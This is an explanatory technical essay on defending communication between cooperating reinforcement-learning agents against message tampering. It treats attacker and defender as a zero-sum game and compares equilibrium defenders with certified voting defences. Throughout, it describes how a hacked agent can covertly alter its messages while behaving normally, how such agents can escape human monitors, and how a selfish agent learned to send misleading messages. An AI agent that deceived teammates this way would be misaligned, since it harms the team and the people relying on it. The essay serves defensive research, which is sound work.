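# Defending communication between agents as a zero-sum game: approximating a Nash equilibrium defender

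## Attacks on messages between agents, and the game theory needed to study them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains several agents at once in a shared environment. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings, acts on them and receives a numerical reward. Agents often cooperate by sending each other messages, so anyone who can alter the messages can steer the agents that act on them. One line of research treats this sabotage as a game between an attacker, who alters messages, and a defender, who tries to detect and repair them. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. The defender trains towards a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. A defender that reaches an equilibrium limits the harm that any attacker in the model can do, including attackers it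 never met in training.

### Why cooperating agents send messages

An agent chooses its actions using a *policy*, a rule that maps what the agent has seen to what it does next. People can write simple policies by hand, such as "brake whenever another car is in the next cell". Usually the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network to make actions that lead to more reward more likely.

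Cooperating agents typically share one reward, yet each observes only part of the situation. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), a review of 29 publications, gives this partial observability as a main reason for agents to communicate. An agent with information about only a small area of its environment has trouble learning the best policy, and messages from other agents provide some of the missing information.

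*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) describes a small traffic simulation that has become a standard example. Cars arrive at random from each direction at a four-way junction on a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with at most ten cars at a time, and each follows a preset route. At every time step, a car either chooses gas and moves one cell along its route, or brakes and stays where it is. Each car observes only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it, so it cannot see a car two cells away. All the cars receive the same reward. Each collision subtracts 10 points from it, and at every step each car on the road subtracts 0.01 points times the number of steps since it arrived, so the penalty for waiting grows over time.

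Before each car moves, its network turns its observation into a message, a list of numbers, and broadcasts it. Every car then receives the average of the other cars' messages, combines that with what it has observed itself, and picks gas or brake. Nobody specifies what the numbers mean. Training on the shared reward shapes the messages and the driving together.

An episode lasted 40 steps and counted as a failure if any cars collided. With the simplest network design, teams failed in 20.6% of episodes without communication and 2.2% with it. The first figure varied a lot between training runs (a standard deviation of 14.1 points), but communication reduced failures with every network design that Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried. Communicating cars avoided collisions in 90% of episodes even with no vision at all. These are old results on a toy problem, but they show how heavily a team can come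 to depend on its messages, even when its cars have no vision to check them against.

The *team return* is the total reward that the cooperating agents collect in an episode. It varies between episodes because cars arrive at random and the policies are often random too, so comparisons use the expected team return U, the average over many episodes.

### What a message attack is

A *message attack* alters the content of messages between agents to lower the team return. Suppose a car coming from the north broadcasts numbers that, after training, cause a car coming from the east to brake. An attacker changes the numbers, the eastern car's network picks gas, and the team loses 10 points.

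An attacker can tamper with messages between agents in several ways. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of drones that communicate over a wireless link, where an attacker might eavesdrop and change messages in transit. Encrypting the link is not enough, because the attacker can instead hack one of the drones and change its messages before it sends them.

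The attack can be hard to notice because only the hacked agent's messages have to change. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) models a malicious agent that keeps the two policies it had as an honest team member, one for choosing actions and one for writing messages, and adds a private third policy. This third policy takes in the agent's history, the messages it has received and the message it is about to send. It outputs an alteration, which the agent adds to the honest message or blends with it. A hacked car could therefore drive exactly as before while its messages cause another car to brake too late.

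Sun and colleagues contrast this with sabotage through physical behaviour. An agent that the attacker forces into odd actions performs badly itself, which reveals the attack. When the attacker changes only messages, it is much harder to work out who sent the bad ones. Learned messages add to the difficulty because, as Wittner notes, people often cannot interpret them. A human monitor can spot a car that stops for no reason, but probably not a wrong value in a list of fifty numbers.

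However, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, name concealment and damage as the attacker's two goals, and these conflict because an attack gets easier to detect as the changes get larger, more frequent or spread over more messages. They also observe that changing an agent's action is often not enough, because a well-trained agent may have several good actions available and take another of them. The attacker therefore has to find the moments when a wrong action does serious harm.

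An attacker has to learn how to alter messages effectively, as experiments by Xue and colleagues show. In one task, a hunting game, three predators on a grid must cooperate to catch prey. At the start of training, the attacker's alterations were little more than random noise and barely changed the team's return. After training, the same attacker cut the return by 40% in one version of the game and 33% in another. In a traffic task, they attacked TarMAC, a system in which each agent weights incoming messages by relevance. The share of successful episodes fell from 99.9% to about 87% on an easy map and from about 95% to 89% on a hard one. The uncertainty around the 89% figure was more than seven points either way, so the hard-map result alone is weak evidence.

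Adding agents to a team dilutes the influence of a single attacker, but this protects the team only if something limits how far a message can stray. In the traffic simulation with ten cars, each message makes up one ninth of the average that another car receives, so an attacker who wants to shift the average by one unit has to shift a single message by nine. In the experiments of *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (2021), on fleets of drones and of self-driving cars that pool what their sensors detect, attacks by a single malicious member became significantly weaker as the number of honest members grew. But those experiments allowed only small alterations to messages. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that moves according to the average of the GPS coordinates it receives, and there the attacker can overcome the dilution by sending an extreme coordinate.

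Having many channels also protects a team less if it relies on only a few of them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, counted the messages in one learned system and found that 30% of the channels carried nearly 70% of the traffic. Their adversary blocks channels without changing the content of messages, so this is not a message attack in the sense used here. But the same few channels would presumably also be good targets for an attacker who can rewrite messages.

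### Why a defence against one attacker is not enough

An obvious defence is a learned *message filter*, which flags suspect messages and repairs them before other agents read them. The designer trains an attacker, holds it fixed, and trains the filter against it until the team's return recovers.

If the attacker in training always tampered with the northern car's messages, the filter was rewarded for repairing those messages. It was never penalised for passing on false messages from the east, because there were none in training. An attacker that can observe the results, or run its own training against the filter, will find this weakness. When Xue and colleagues froze a filter and retrained the attacker, the team return fell again. Sun and colleagues list learned filters among the defences that have no guarantee against adaptive attackers.

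One could then retrain the filter against the new attacker, but the attacker can adapt again, and this cycle may repeat with the filter always one step behind. Sun and colleagues avoid this by not modelling the attacker at all. Each agent works out what it would do on many different subsets of its messages and takes the majority choice (or the median, for continuous actions). Under certain conditions, this defence withstands any alteration, provided that the attacker controls fewer than half of the messages. Another approach is to model the attacker's adaptation explicitly and look for a defence that still works once the attacker has finished adapting, which requires some game theory.

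### The terms, in a game small enough for a table

In an invented game at the traffic junction, one car comes from the north and one from the east. In each episode, the attacker can tamper with one car's messages and the filter can repair one car's messages. If the filter picks the same car as the attacker, the team's return is -1 because of ordinary delay. If it picks the other car, the cars collide and the team's return is -11.

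| | Attacker tampers with north | Attacker tampers with east |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter repairs north** | −1 | −11 |
| **Filter repairs east** | −11 | −1 |

The game is *zero-sum* because the attacker's payoff is the negative of the team return, so when the team gets −11, the attacker gets +11. The modeller assumes that the attacker wants only a low team return.

A *best response* is the policy that does best against a fixed opponent. If the filter always repairs north, the attacker's best response is to tamper with east. The filter's best response is then to repair east, and the attacker's is to switch to north. This cycle of retraining never ends, because in every cell of the table one player can do better by switching.

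The filter can stop the cycle by being unpredictable. A *mixture*, which textbooks call a mixed strategy, is a probability distribution over policies from which the player draws one at random. The filter might toss a fair coin before each episode and repair north on heads, east on tails. The expected team return is then −6 whichever car the attacker picks, even if the attacker knows about the coin, as long as it cannot see how the coin landed. Uneven odds let the attacker lower the return. If the filter repairs north 70% of the time, the attacker does better by tampering with east, and the expected return drops to −8.

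A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. In the equilibrium here, both players choose by tossing fair coins. The filter gets −6 whatever it does against the attacker's coin, and the attacker can do no better against the filter's. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* describes an equilibrium as a situation where each player's action is optimal given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. A filter trained against one frozen attacker meets the first condition, but it fails the second as soon as the attacker changes.

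Against an attacker who always tampers with north, a filter that always repairs north gets −1, while the coin-tossing filter gets −6. A defender who plays the equilibrium gives up that gain for protection against an attacker who would exploit a filter that always repairs north. The glossary in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines a maximin strategy as a player's best choice when judged by its worst case. In a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many policies, the maximin strategies are also the equilibrium strategies, by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

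When policies are neural networks, the game's payoffs can't be written in a table, because each setting of a network's weights is a different policy and there are far too many to list. So researchers can only approximate an equilibrium, which causes most of the practical difficulty.

### Where the approach comes from

*Communication in the Presence of Jamming* (McEliece, 1983) models a communicator and a jammer as players in a two-person zero-sum game. The payoff is mutual information, which measures how much the received signal reveals about the one sent. A generalisation of the minimax theorem shows that both players have optimal strategies, and that these are memoryless, so neither player gains by taking earlier transmissions into account. For a team of agents, a more natural payoff is what the team achieves with the information, since one false message at the right moment can do more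 harm than a stretch of noise.

Research on adversarial messages between learning agents came much later. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooperative team on tasks such as covering the cells of a grid, then replaced one member with an agent that pursued only its own reward. Trained while the rest of the team stayed fixed, the new agent learned to send misleading messages and clearly outperformed the cooperative team, although it was not rewarded for doing harm. Misleading the others increased its own reward because the agents were competing for a limited pool. The game was not zero-sum, since the new agent's gain did not have to equal the team's loss. Xue and colleagues later described the work as deception by random noise, but the agent had learned what to send.

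Xue and colleagues studied message attacks by searching for an equilibrium between attacker and defender. They defined the defender's payoff as the expected team return and the attacker's as its negative, then used policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly trains best responses for both players and adds them to a collection. The resulting defender is a mixture of several message filters.

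## What an equilibrium defender guarantees

If a defender plays its Nash equilibrium strategy, no attacker in the model can push the expected team return below v, the value of the game. A small invented game shows where this lower bound comes from and how far the return can fall below it when the modeller overlooks an attack.

### Two scouts

An agent receives reports from two scouts, A and B, and can also act on its own observations alone. The defender decides whether the agent trusts A, trusts B or ignores both. The attacker decides whether to corrupt A's report, corrupt B's report, or degrade both, say by adding moderate noise. The expected team returns are:

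| | Corrupt A | Corrupt B | Degrade both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust A** | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| **Trust B** | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| **Ignore both** | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An honest report from A gives the agent 10, and one from B gives it 8. If the agent ignores both, it gets 5 whatever the attacker does, because it then uses nothing the attacker can tamper with.

Suppose at first that the modeller has thought of only two attacks, corrupting A and corrupting B. A defender that always trusts the same scout gets 2, because the attacker corrupts that scout. A defender that trusts A with probability p, and B otherwise, expects 2p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 6p if the attacker corrupts A, and 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p if the attacker corrupts B. The attacker picks whichever is lower. Raising p lowers the first return and raises the second, so the defender does best where they are equal, at p = 3/7. The expected return is then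 38/7, about 5.43, against either attack.

Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, call this method equalising payoffs. It gives the right answer only if the mixture includes the right options. Here that meant assuming that the defender never ignores both scouts, which can be checked from the attacker's side. If the attacker corrupts A with probability 4/7 and B with probability 3/7, the defender's expected payoff is 38/7 if it trusts either scout and 5 if it ignores both. No mixture of the three options can beat 38/7 against that attacker, so 38/7 is the value of this version of the game.

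The defender trusts A, the more useful scout, less than half the time. If it trusted both scouts equally, the attacker would corrupt A rather than B, for a return of 5 instead of 6. Trusting B more often removes that advantage.

Now suppose the attacker can also degrade both reports. If it does, trusting either scout gives 4, so the 3/7 mixture guarantees only 4. The value of this three-attack game is 5, and the defender can guarantee it only by always ignoring both scouts, since any chance of trusting one lowers the return below 5 when the attacker degrades both. The 5 where "ignore both" meets "degrade both" is the lowest number in its row and the highest in its column, which Karlin and Peres call a saddle point.

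This equilibrium defender does not use communication. It gets 5 even when the attacker corrupts B and an honest report from A would have brought 10. Whether this trade-off is sensible depends on how often attacks happen. A modeller who expects periods without attacks can include a probability of no attack in the game.

### Why the floor holds

In the game with two attacks, moving second is worth 3 points if neither player can randomise. A defender that commits first ignores both scouts, and the team gets 5. If the attacker commits first, it corrupts A, the defender trusts B, and the team gets 8. If both players can randomise, the team gets 5.43 whoever moves first.

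John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this happens in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many policies on each side. Write U(d, a) for the expected team return when the defender plays the mixture d and the attacker plays the mixture a. The minimax theorem is the equation

max over d of [min over a of U(d, a)] = min over a of [max over d of U(d, a)] = v.

On the left, the defender commits to a mixture first and the attacker, knowing it, picks the most harmful reply. On the right, the attacker commits first and the defender replies.

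Let d\* and a\* be an equilibrium pair, which the theorem ensures exists in a finite game. The attacker cannot gain by changing its strategy alone, so U(d\*, a) ≥ U(d\*, a\*) for every attacker a, and the worst-case return of d\* is U(d\*, a\*). The defender cannot gain by changing its strategy alone either, so U(d, a\*) ≤ U(d\*, a\*) for every defender d, and no defender can guarantee more than U(d\*, a\*). U(d\*, a\*) is therefore the highest return that any defender can guarantee, which is the definition of v.

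The defender does not need to keep the mixture secret, because the inequality holds for every a, including an attack chosen after reading the defender's code and learning all its probabilities. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the value as what a player can guarantee regardless of the other player's strategy.

The guarantee does not depend on the attacker's motive either. A real attacker may want something other than a low team return, like the selfish agent that Blumenkamp and Prorok trained. If its messages are among those that the model allows, the floor still holds, and the team will often do better than v. A defender that is wrong about the motive misses some return that it could have collected.

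Each player in the scouts game makes only one decision. In a real episode, each player makes many decisions and sees only part of what happens. The theorem still applies if each row and column of the table stands for a complete policy, a plan for every sequence of observations. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, point out that this conversion makes the game doubly exponentially larger in general. For example, a player who sees one of two signals at each of ten steps can face 2,046 different histories. If the player has two actions to choose from after each history, there are 2^2046 deterministic policies, a number with more than 600 digits.

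The minimax equation can fail in games with infinitely many policies. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, neither can guarantee anything, because whoever commits first to a mixture will almost always lose to a sufficiently large number. Message attacks probably don't have this problem, since a computer stores messages and network weights with finite precision and episodes end. In a related game, where an attacker alters inputs to fool a classifier, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that the two sides of the minimax equation are equal when both players can randomise.

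### When the defender is only close to equilibrium

Training only approximates an equilibrium, so the defender's worst-case return can fall below the game's value v, but by no more than the equilibrium gap, which is the sum of both players' regrets.

To see why, take any pair of strategies d and a. Let W be the worst-case return of d, the lowest that any modelled attacker can force on it. Let B be the highest expected return that any defender could get against a. The defender's regret is B − U(d, a), what it would gain by switching to a best response. The attacker's regret is U(d, a) − W. Adding them cancels U(d, a), so

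equilibrium gap = B − W.

B is at least v, because an equilibrium defender would get at least v against a, and B is the best any defender can do against a. So W = B − gap ≥ v − gap.

The bound also holds for the 3/7 mixture in the game with three attacks, paired with the attacker who corrupts A with probability 4/7 and B otherwise. The expected return is 5.43. The attacker could lower it to 4 by degrading both scouts, so its regret is 1.43. The defender's regret is 0, since trusting either scout gives 5.43 against this attacker and ignoring both gives less. The gap is therefore 1.43 and the value is 5, so the bound is 3.57. The true worst-case return is 4, which is above the bound.

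The defender's zero regret does not show that it is robust, because regret compares a player's result with the best it could get against its current opponent. This defender has adapted perfectly to an attacker that does not yet use its best attack, so the defender's weakness appears as the attacker's regret. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) divides the same total by how far each player's worst case falls short of the value, v. The defender's worst case is 4, which is 1 below v = 5. The attacker's mixture falls short by 0.43, because it lets a defender get 5.43 instead of 5. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2020) has the same decomposition for games with many steps. The decomposition explains why the bound was loose by exactly 0.43, since the bound counts the attacker's shortfall as well as the defender's.

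The calculation also bounds the value of the game, since W ≤ v ≤ B for any pair of strategies. In the example, 4 ≤ 5 ≤ 5.43. These bounds are useful because nobody knows v in advance for a game between neural networks.

Anyone who applies the bound to published numbers should check how the paper defines its terms. Bighashdel and colleagues use "exploitability" for the sum of the regrets in a two-player zero-sum game, but Timbers and colleagues divide that sum by the number of players. In the example, dividing gives 0.71. A reader who subtracted 0.71 from 5 would wrongly conclude that the defender is guaranteed 4.29, when the attacker can push the return below that. Zhang and Sandholm define an ε-Nash equilibrium as a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. Each regret can be as large as ε, so the gap can reach 2ε and the floor is v − 2ε.

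W and B are the results of exact best responses, but with neural policies a designer can only train approximate ones. Bighashdel and colleagues note that approximate best responses give a lower bound on regret. The measured gap is therefore too small, and the floor calculated from it too high, by an unknown amount.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only attacks in the modelled set. In the scouts game, with one column missing, the defender's supposed guarantee was 5.43, but its return was 4. A designer may leave out quite ordinary attacks. Xue and colleagues assume that, because malicious agents want to stay hidden, they do not communicate or cooperate with each other. An equilibrium of that game therefore gives no guarantee against two hacked agents that coordinate their lies.

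Adding attacks to the model can only lower the value v, and perhaps not by much. If the defender can ignore all messages and the attacker can change only messages, v is at least what the team earns without communication. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a game in which an attacker writes prompts, a defender answers them, and a reward model scores the answers. It proves that a defender at equilibrium scores at least zero on any prompt, assuming that a plain refusal scores exactly zero. Refusing corresponds to ignoring both scouts. But this guarantee covers only a defender at equilibrium in the full game. The designer of the 3/7 mixture overlooked an attack, so the mixture never ignored both scouts, even though that option was available.

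The defender's random draw also has to stay hidden from the attacker, like the coin toss at the traffic junction. Under the rules of the game in Karlin and Peres, the players choose without seeing each other's selection. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier does better in the worst case. There too, the attacker optimises against the whole distribution without seeing the draw.

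Randomising can harm the defender if the attacker sees the draw. In the game with two attacks, an attacker who always sees it corrupts the trusted scout every time, and the return falls from 5.43 to 2. Ignoring both scouts returns 5, so mixing gains only 0.43. If the attacker sees the draw in more than one episode in eight, the defender would do better to ignore both scouts.

The team's behaviour can reveal the defender's random draw. If the defender draws a message filter at the start of a long episode and keeps it, the attacker can tamper with one message, watch how the team reacts, and work out which filter it is facing. The guarantee still holds if the modelled attacker could observe and react to the same things, because the equilibrium already accounts for this. It can fail if the real attacker sees more than the modelled one did. A predictable random number generator would also reveal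 the draw.

The game also has to match deployment. Designers usually estimate returns in a simulator, and errors in those estimates carry over to the floor. If every true expected return is within η of the simulated one, the true worst case is within η of the simulated worst case. For example, suppose scout B's sensors work less well in the field, so trusting an honest B brings 6 instead of 8. When the attacker corrupts A, the 3/7 mixture then gets 30/7, about 4.29, which is below the guaranteed 5.43 (and below 5) even without a new kind of attack.

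Lastly, the guarantee applies only to the average return. When the attacker corrupts A, the defender with the 3/7 mixture gets 2 in 43% of episodes and 8 in the rest, for an expected return of 5.43. The average over 100 episodes will typically be within about 0.3 of that. This is fine for a delivery fleet if only the total return matters, but it is a poor guarantee if a return of 2 means that a drone hits someone. *MAGIC* (2026), another work on attackers and defenders of language models, raises this objection to *Chasing Moving Targets*, arguing that a non-negative expected reward allows individual answers to be unsafe as long as others make up for them. A designer who cares about the worst episodes can change the payoff to punish low returns more heavily, but the floor then applies to the average of the new payoff.

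### A certificate that does not model the attacker

The message-ensemble policy of Sun and colleagues, which takes a vote among subsets of messages, has a different kind of guarantee, called a *certificate*. This is a mathematical proof that a bounded amount of tampering cannot change a decision beyond stated limits, whatever method the attacker uses.

In a team of N agents, each agent receives N − 1 messages. The attacker can replace up to C of them with anything, and the receiving agent does not know which. During training, with no attacker present, each agent learns to act on its own history and k messages chosen at random from those it received. At deployment, the agent runs this policy on every subset of k messages and takes the action chosen most often, or the median for continuous actions such as a speed.

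With ten agents and k = 2, an agent receives nine messages and can form 36 pairs. If two messages are corrupt, 21 pairs are clean, meaning they contain only honest messages, and 15 contain at least one corrupt message. Because the clean pairs are in the majority, the median must lie between two values that came from clean pairs. (Likewise, the median of five numbers always lies within the range of any three of them.) In Sun and colleagues' example, if the clean subsets suggest speeds between 40 and 50 miles per hour, the agent will drive at a speed in that range.

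Voting on discrete actions, such as gas or brake, needs an extra condition. Fifteen of the 36 pairs could all vote for whatever the attacker wants, so an action is certified only if it gets at least 16 votes, which means at least one clean pair voted for it. The agent can check this condition at every step, but meeting it depends on how far the honest messages agree. If the votes are spread so widely that no action gets 16, there is no certificate for that step.

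The limit of fewer than half of the messages holds only if k is small enough. The formula for continuous actions gives these limits for an agent that receives nine messages:

| Messages per subset (k) | Subsets | Corrupt messages tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 36 | 2 |
| 3 | 84 | 1 |
| 4 | 126 | 1 |

A small k makes a subset less likely to contain a corrupt message, but each vote then rests on less information. Sun and colleagues recommend the largest k that still covers the number of corrupt messages one expects. The number of subsets also grows quickly, and the policy would have to run once for each, which means 118,755 runs with 30 agents and k = 5. The agent can vote over a random sample of subsets instead, but then the certificate holds only with high probability.

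Sun and colleagues set k = 2 and trained attackers to minimise the reward of one chosen victim. In a food-gathering task with nine agents and an inventory task with ten, the defended victim earned about as much with one or two corrupt messages as with none, as the theory predicts. With three, which is beyond the certified number, it still did better than an agent with no defence and an agent trained in alternation with an attacker. The alternating training was no more robust than no defence. Sun and colleagues did not compare their method with an equilibrium defender, so we don't know which would do better on the same task.

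The certificate covers the agent's action and implies only a weaker guarantee about its return. With discrete actions, if the vote condition holds at every step, the return under attack is no lower than the lowest return the agent could get from clean subsets with no attacker. This bound applies to every episode, which an equilibrium cannot guarantee. But the lowest return assumes the worst choice of subsets at every step, so the bound may be far below normal performance. The proof also covers a single agent, with the rest of the team following fixed policies.

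For continuous actions, the bound is on the expected return:

return under attack ≥ clean return − (ε_R + γ V_max ε_P) / (1 − γ).

ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the clean range, ε_P measures how differently two such actions can affect what happens next, V_max is the largest possible size of the long-run return, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count. The bound can easily be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99, V_max = 100, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_P = 0.01, the subtracted term is 109, which is more than the largest possible return. The bound is even looser in a deterministic world, where two slightly different speeds always lead to two different positions, so ε_P takes its maximum value of 2 however close together the positions are.

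The median action can also be a bad one. If half of the clean subsets lead to steering left around a tree and the other half to steering right, the median may be to drive straight into it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that actions within the clean range can be unsafe in extreme cases.

Even so, the certificate covers things that an equilibrium does not. It holds whatever the corrupt messages contain, including attacks that nobody has thought of, and even if the attackers coordinate. An agent that votes over all subsets has no random draw to hide, so the attacker can know everything about it. The guarantee about actions also doesn't depend on a simulator or on how well anyone trained an attacker. The designer has to be right only about the number of corrupt messages. That is much less to get right than a complete set of attacks, but it is not trivial. *Robust Multi-agent Communication via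 Multi-view Message Certification* (2023), which proposes another certified defence, criticises earlier work for assuming that only a limited number of channels come under attack.

An equilibrium defender can help where voting cannot. The voting certificate covers only attacks on fewer than half of the messages, which with two scouts means none. It therefore guarantees nothing in the scouts game, while an equilibrium defender gets a team return of 5.43 or 5, depending on the attacks. An equilibrium defender can also handle an attacker who controls most of the messages, as long as the model includes that attacker. And because the payoff is the team return, it weighs the value of each message against the risk of trusting it.

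Voting has trouble with that last point. Sun and colleagues' method relies on honest messages overlapping, so that different subsets suggest similar actions. Suppose only one of nine agents sending messages can see a car approaching. Its message appears in 8 of the 36 possible pairs of messages, so the other 28 pairs can outvote those 8 even with no attacker present, unless the policy has been trained to brake whenever it lacks a report. If they do, the resulting action is fully certified but causes a collision.

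Sun and colleagues suggest filtering out suspicious messages before the vote, by checking whether each message on its own would lead the agent to an action far from the median. In a team of 30 with three corrupt messages, the largest certified k is 5. If the filter correctly removes one corrupt message, k can rise to 8, which lets the agent use more of its teammates' information. But the filter is not certified. If it removes an honest message instead and the agent still uses k = 8, only 35% of the subsets are clean and the guarantee no longer holds.

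## Specifying the players, their information and the payoff

Before searching for an equilibrium, the designer has to specify what the attacker and the defender can each do, what they can see and what the payoff measures. If the model leaves out something the real attacker can do, the guaranteed return v is wrong, and the designer may find out only during an attack. If it leaves out something the defender could have done, the guarantee still holds but is lower than it needed to be. Xue and colleagues state most of their choices openly, which makes their model a good example.

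### The team and its messages

The model of the team is a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process with communication*, which is standard in the field. No agent sees the full state of the world. At every step, each agent gets an observation, then picks an action and writes a message based on its own history and the messages it has received. A communication protocol determines who receives which messages and in what form. The next state and a reward shared by all the agents depend on their joint action and on chance. Messages have no direct effect on the state, so an attacker who alters only messages can do harm only through the agents that read them.

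The protocol belongs in the model because it determines how much influence one message has. In the traffic simulation, each car receives a plain average of the messages. In TarMAC, a message consists of a signature and a value, and each receiver gives more weight to messages whose signature matches its query. An attacker who can alter the signature as well as the value can increase the weight of its false message. A model that lets the attacker alter only the value would miss this.

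Xue and colleagues first train the team without an attacker, then freeze its policies while the attacker and the filter play their game. This keeps the game small (their networks have three layers of 64 neurons) and lets a designer add a filter to an existing system. But the defender loses a fallback. In the scouts game, the agent can ignore both reports and still get 5, because it knows how to act on its own observations. A frozen team has only ever acted with messages, so if the filter blanks them all, the team may do much worse than one that learned to manage without them. A designer therefore cannot assume that v is at least what a team without communication would earn. Retraining the agents alongside the filter would restore the fallback but make the game larger.

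### What the attacker can change

In this model, a malicious agent computes the message m that it would honestly send and an alteration δ. It then sends either m + δ or the blend (1 − ω)m + ωδ, where ω ranges from 0 (the honest message) to 1 (δ alone). The agent otherwise behaves as before.

That last assumption suits an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but a hacked car need not drive well. It could send false messages and also stop in the middle of the junction. A filter that only repairs messages can do nothing about the stopped car, and an equilibrium of the message game gives no guarantee against an attacker who does both.

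Neither formula limits the size of δ, because Xue and colleagues draw it from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit. They discourage large alterations with a small penalty in the attacker's training objective. Much other work sets a hard limit on the distance between the honest input and the altered one. Sun and colleagues object that such limits miss realistic attacks. Replacing one word in a sentence, or shifting a signal by a few bits, moves a message far by the usual measures of distance, but the result can look normal. They therefore limit only how many messages the attacker alters. Standen and colleagues limit both the distance and the number of messages altered per step, and add a rule for which steps to attack.

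A limit on the attacker that is too tight is dangerous because a real attacker will ignore it. A limit that is too loose lowers the defender's return, because if the attacker can replace every message with anything, the defender may do best to stop listening. It is better to base limits on facts about the system than on guesses about how subtle an attacker will want to be. For example, the message format may allow only numbers between −1 and 1, and a receiver can discard a reported position that is not on the map.

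Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, limit how often the attacker is in control. At each step, another agent in the victim's environment follows the attacker's policy with probability ε and its original policy otherwise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the attack cannot change the victim's return by more than 2ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this bound is 2, and the maximum return is 10. For γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 200 but the maximum return is 100, so the bound is useless for long episodes even if the attacker rarely gets control. The blend weight ω resembles ε but gives no such bound, because a small change to a message can flip a receiver's decision.

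The attacker may also attack something other than messages. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran 82,620 experiments on tasks such as traffic control and flying swarms of quadrotors, with 13 kinds of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment. Policies that withstood noise in every agent's actions could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. None of the disturbances was a message attack, and most of the agents had learned without any disturbance, so the study is only indirect evidence about trained filters. Still, it gives little reason to hope that a defence against one kind of attack will work against another.

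### Which agents, and how many

In their experiments, Xue and colleagues pick the malicious agent at random, but a real attacker would pick the most useful one. In one of their tasks, a battle in the video game StarCraft II, only one unit can see where the enemies are, and its teammates depend on its messages. Corrupting that unit presumably does far more harm than corrupting any other.

Leaving the choice of attack to chance can mislead the defender. In the scouts game with two attacks, suppose the modeller picks the corrupt scout by a fair coin flip. Trusting A then gets the team 2 if A is corrupt and 10 if B is, an average of 6, while trusting B gets an average of 5. The defender therefore always trusts A and expects 6. But an attacker who can choose will always corrupt A, and the team will get 2.

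Xue and colleagues assume that the honest agents do not know who is malicious. They call this Byzantine failure, a term from fault-tolerant computing for components that keep running but cannot be trusted. The assumption seems reasonable, since a team that knew which agent was malicious could ignore it. Xue and colleagues trained filters against one attacker and, in other tests, against two attackers in a team of four. With two, the filter still restored cooperation but needed many more training steps. They tested each filter only against the number of attackers it had trained against, so the results do not show what happens when the designer gets the number wrong.

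Xue and colleagues assume that malicious agents do not cooperate. This excludes an attacker who hacks two agents and trains their lies together beforehand, even though the agents then need not exchange anything during the episode. Suppose a car enters the junction only if two other cars both report that it is clear. If only one of them lies, the car does not enter. An attacker who trains the two liars separately, as Xue and colleagues do, sees no reward for the first lie and may never discover the attack, whereas one who trains them together will find it easily. Existing defences seem weak against such attacks. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that established robust training methods, which often assume an attack on one agent at a time, are highly susceptible to coordinated attacks on several.

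The defender's guarantee is the same whether or not the liars can share a random draw, because once the defender has fixed its mixture, some single pair of lies does at least as much harm as any random combination of pairs. But the guarantee does depend on whether the liars can share what they see during the episode, because each can then base its lies on information it would not have alone.

### What each side sees

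Xue and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only what the hacked agent sees. They give it no access to the team's networks because they consider full access too idealistic. Standen and colleagues assume full access in order to explore the worst case.

An equilibrium defender's guarantee already holds against an attacker who has read its code, so it matters little whether we assume the attacker has that knowledge. The attacker does gain if it can see which filter the defender has randomly drawn.

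Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, show how the attackers' information affects the team's best strategy in a related problem, where hacked agents overwrite their own actions instead of their messages. If the attackers see the team's planned actions first, the team loses nothing by following a fixed plan that depends only on the step and the current state. Randomising between plans doesn't help in this case, because when the attackers see which plan was drawn, the worst-case result of the mixture is the average of the plans' worst-case results, which is never better than the best of them. If the attackers must choose without seeing the team's actions, the team may need to randomise.

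A malicious agent in Xue and colleagues' model probably has partial information about which filter is in use. Like any other agent, it receives messages that have presumably passed through the filter, so it can look for clues in them.

The filter has much less information than the attacker. Its detector takes in one message and outputs the probability that the message is malicious. A reconstructor then rewrites the flagged messages, also one at a time. Neither has memory or compares messages. Suppose a car reports that it is in one cell and, a step later, that it is six cells away. Each report is plausible on its own, and only a filter with memory could tell that one must be false. An attacker can also send exactly what an honest agent would send in some other situation. The filter then gets the same input in both cases and has to treat them alike, however long it trains.

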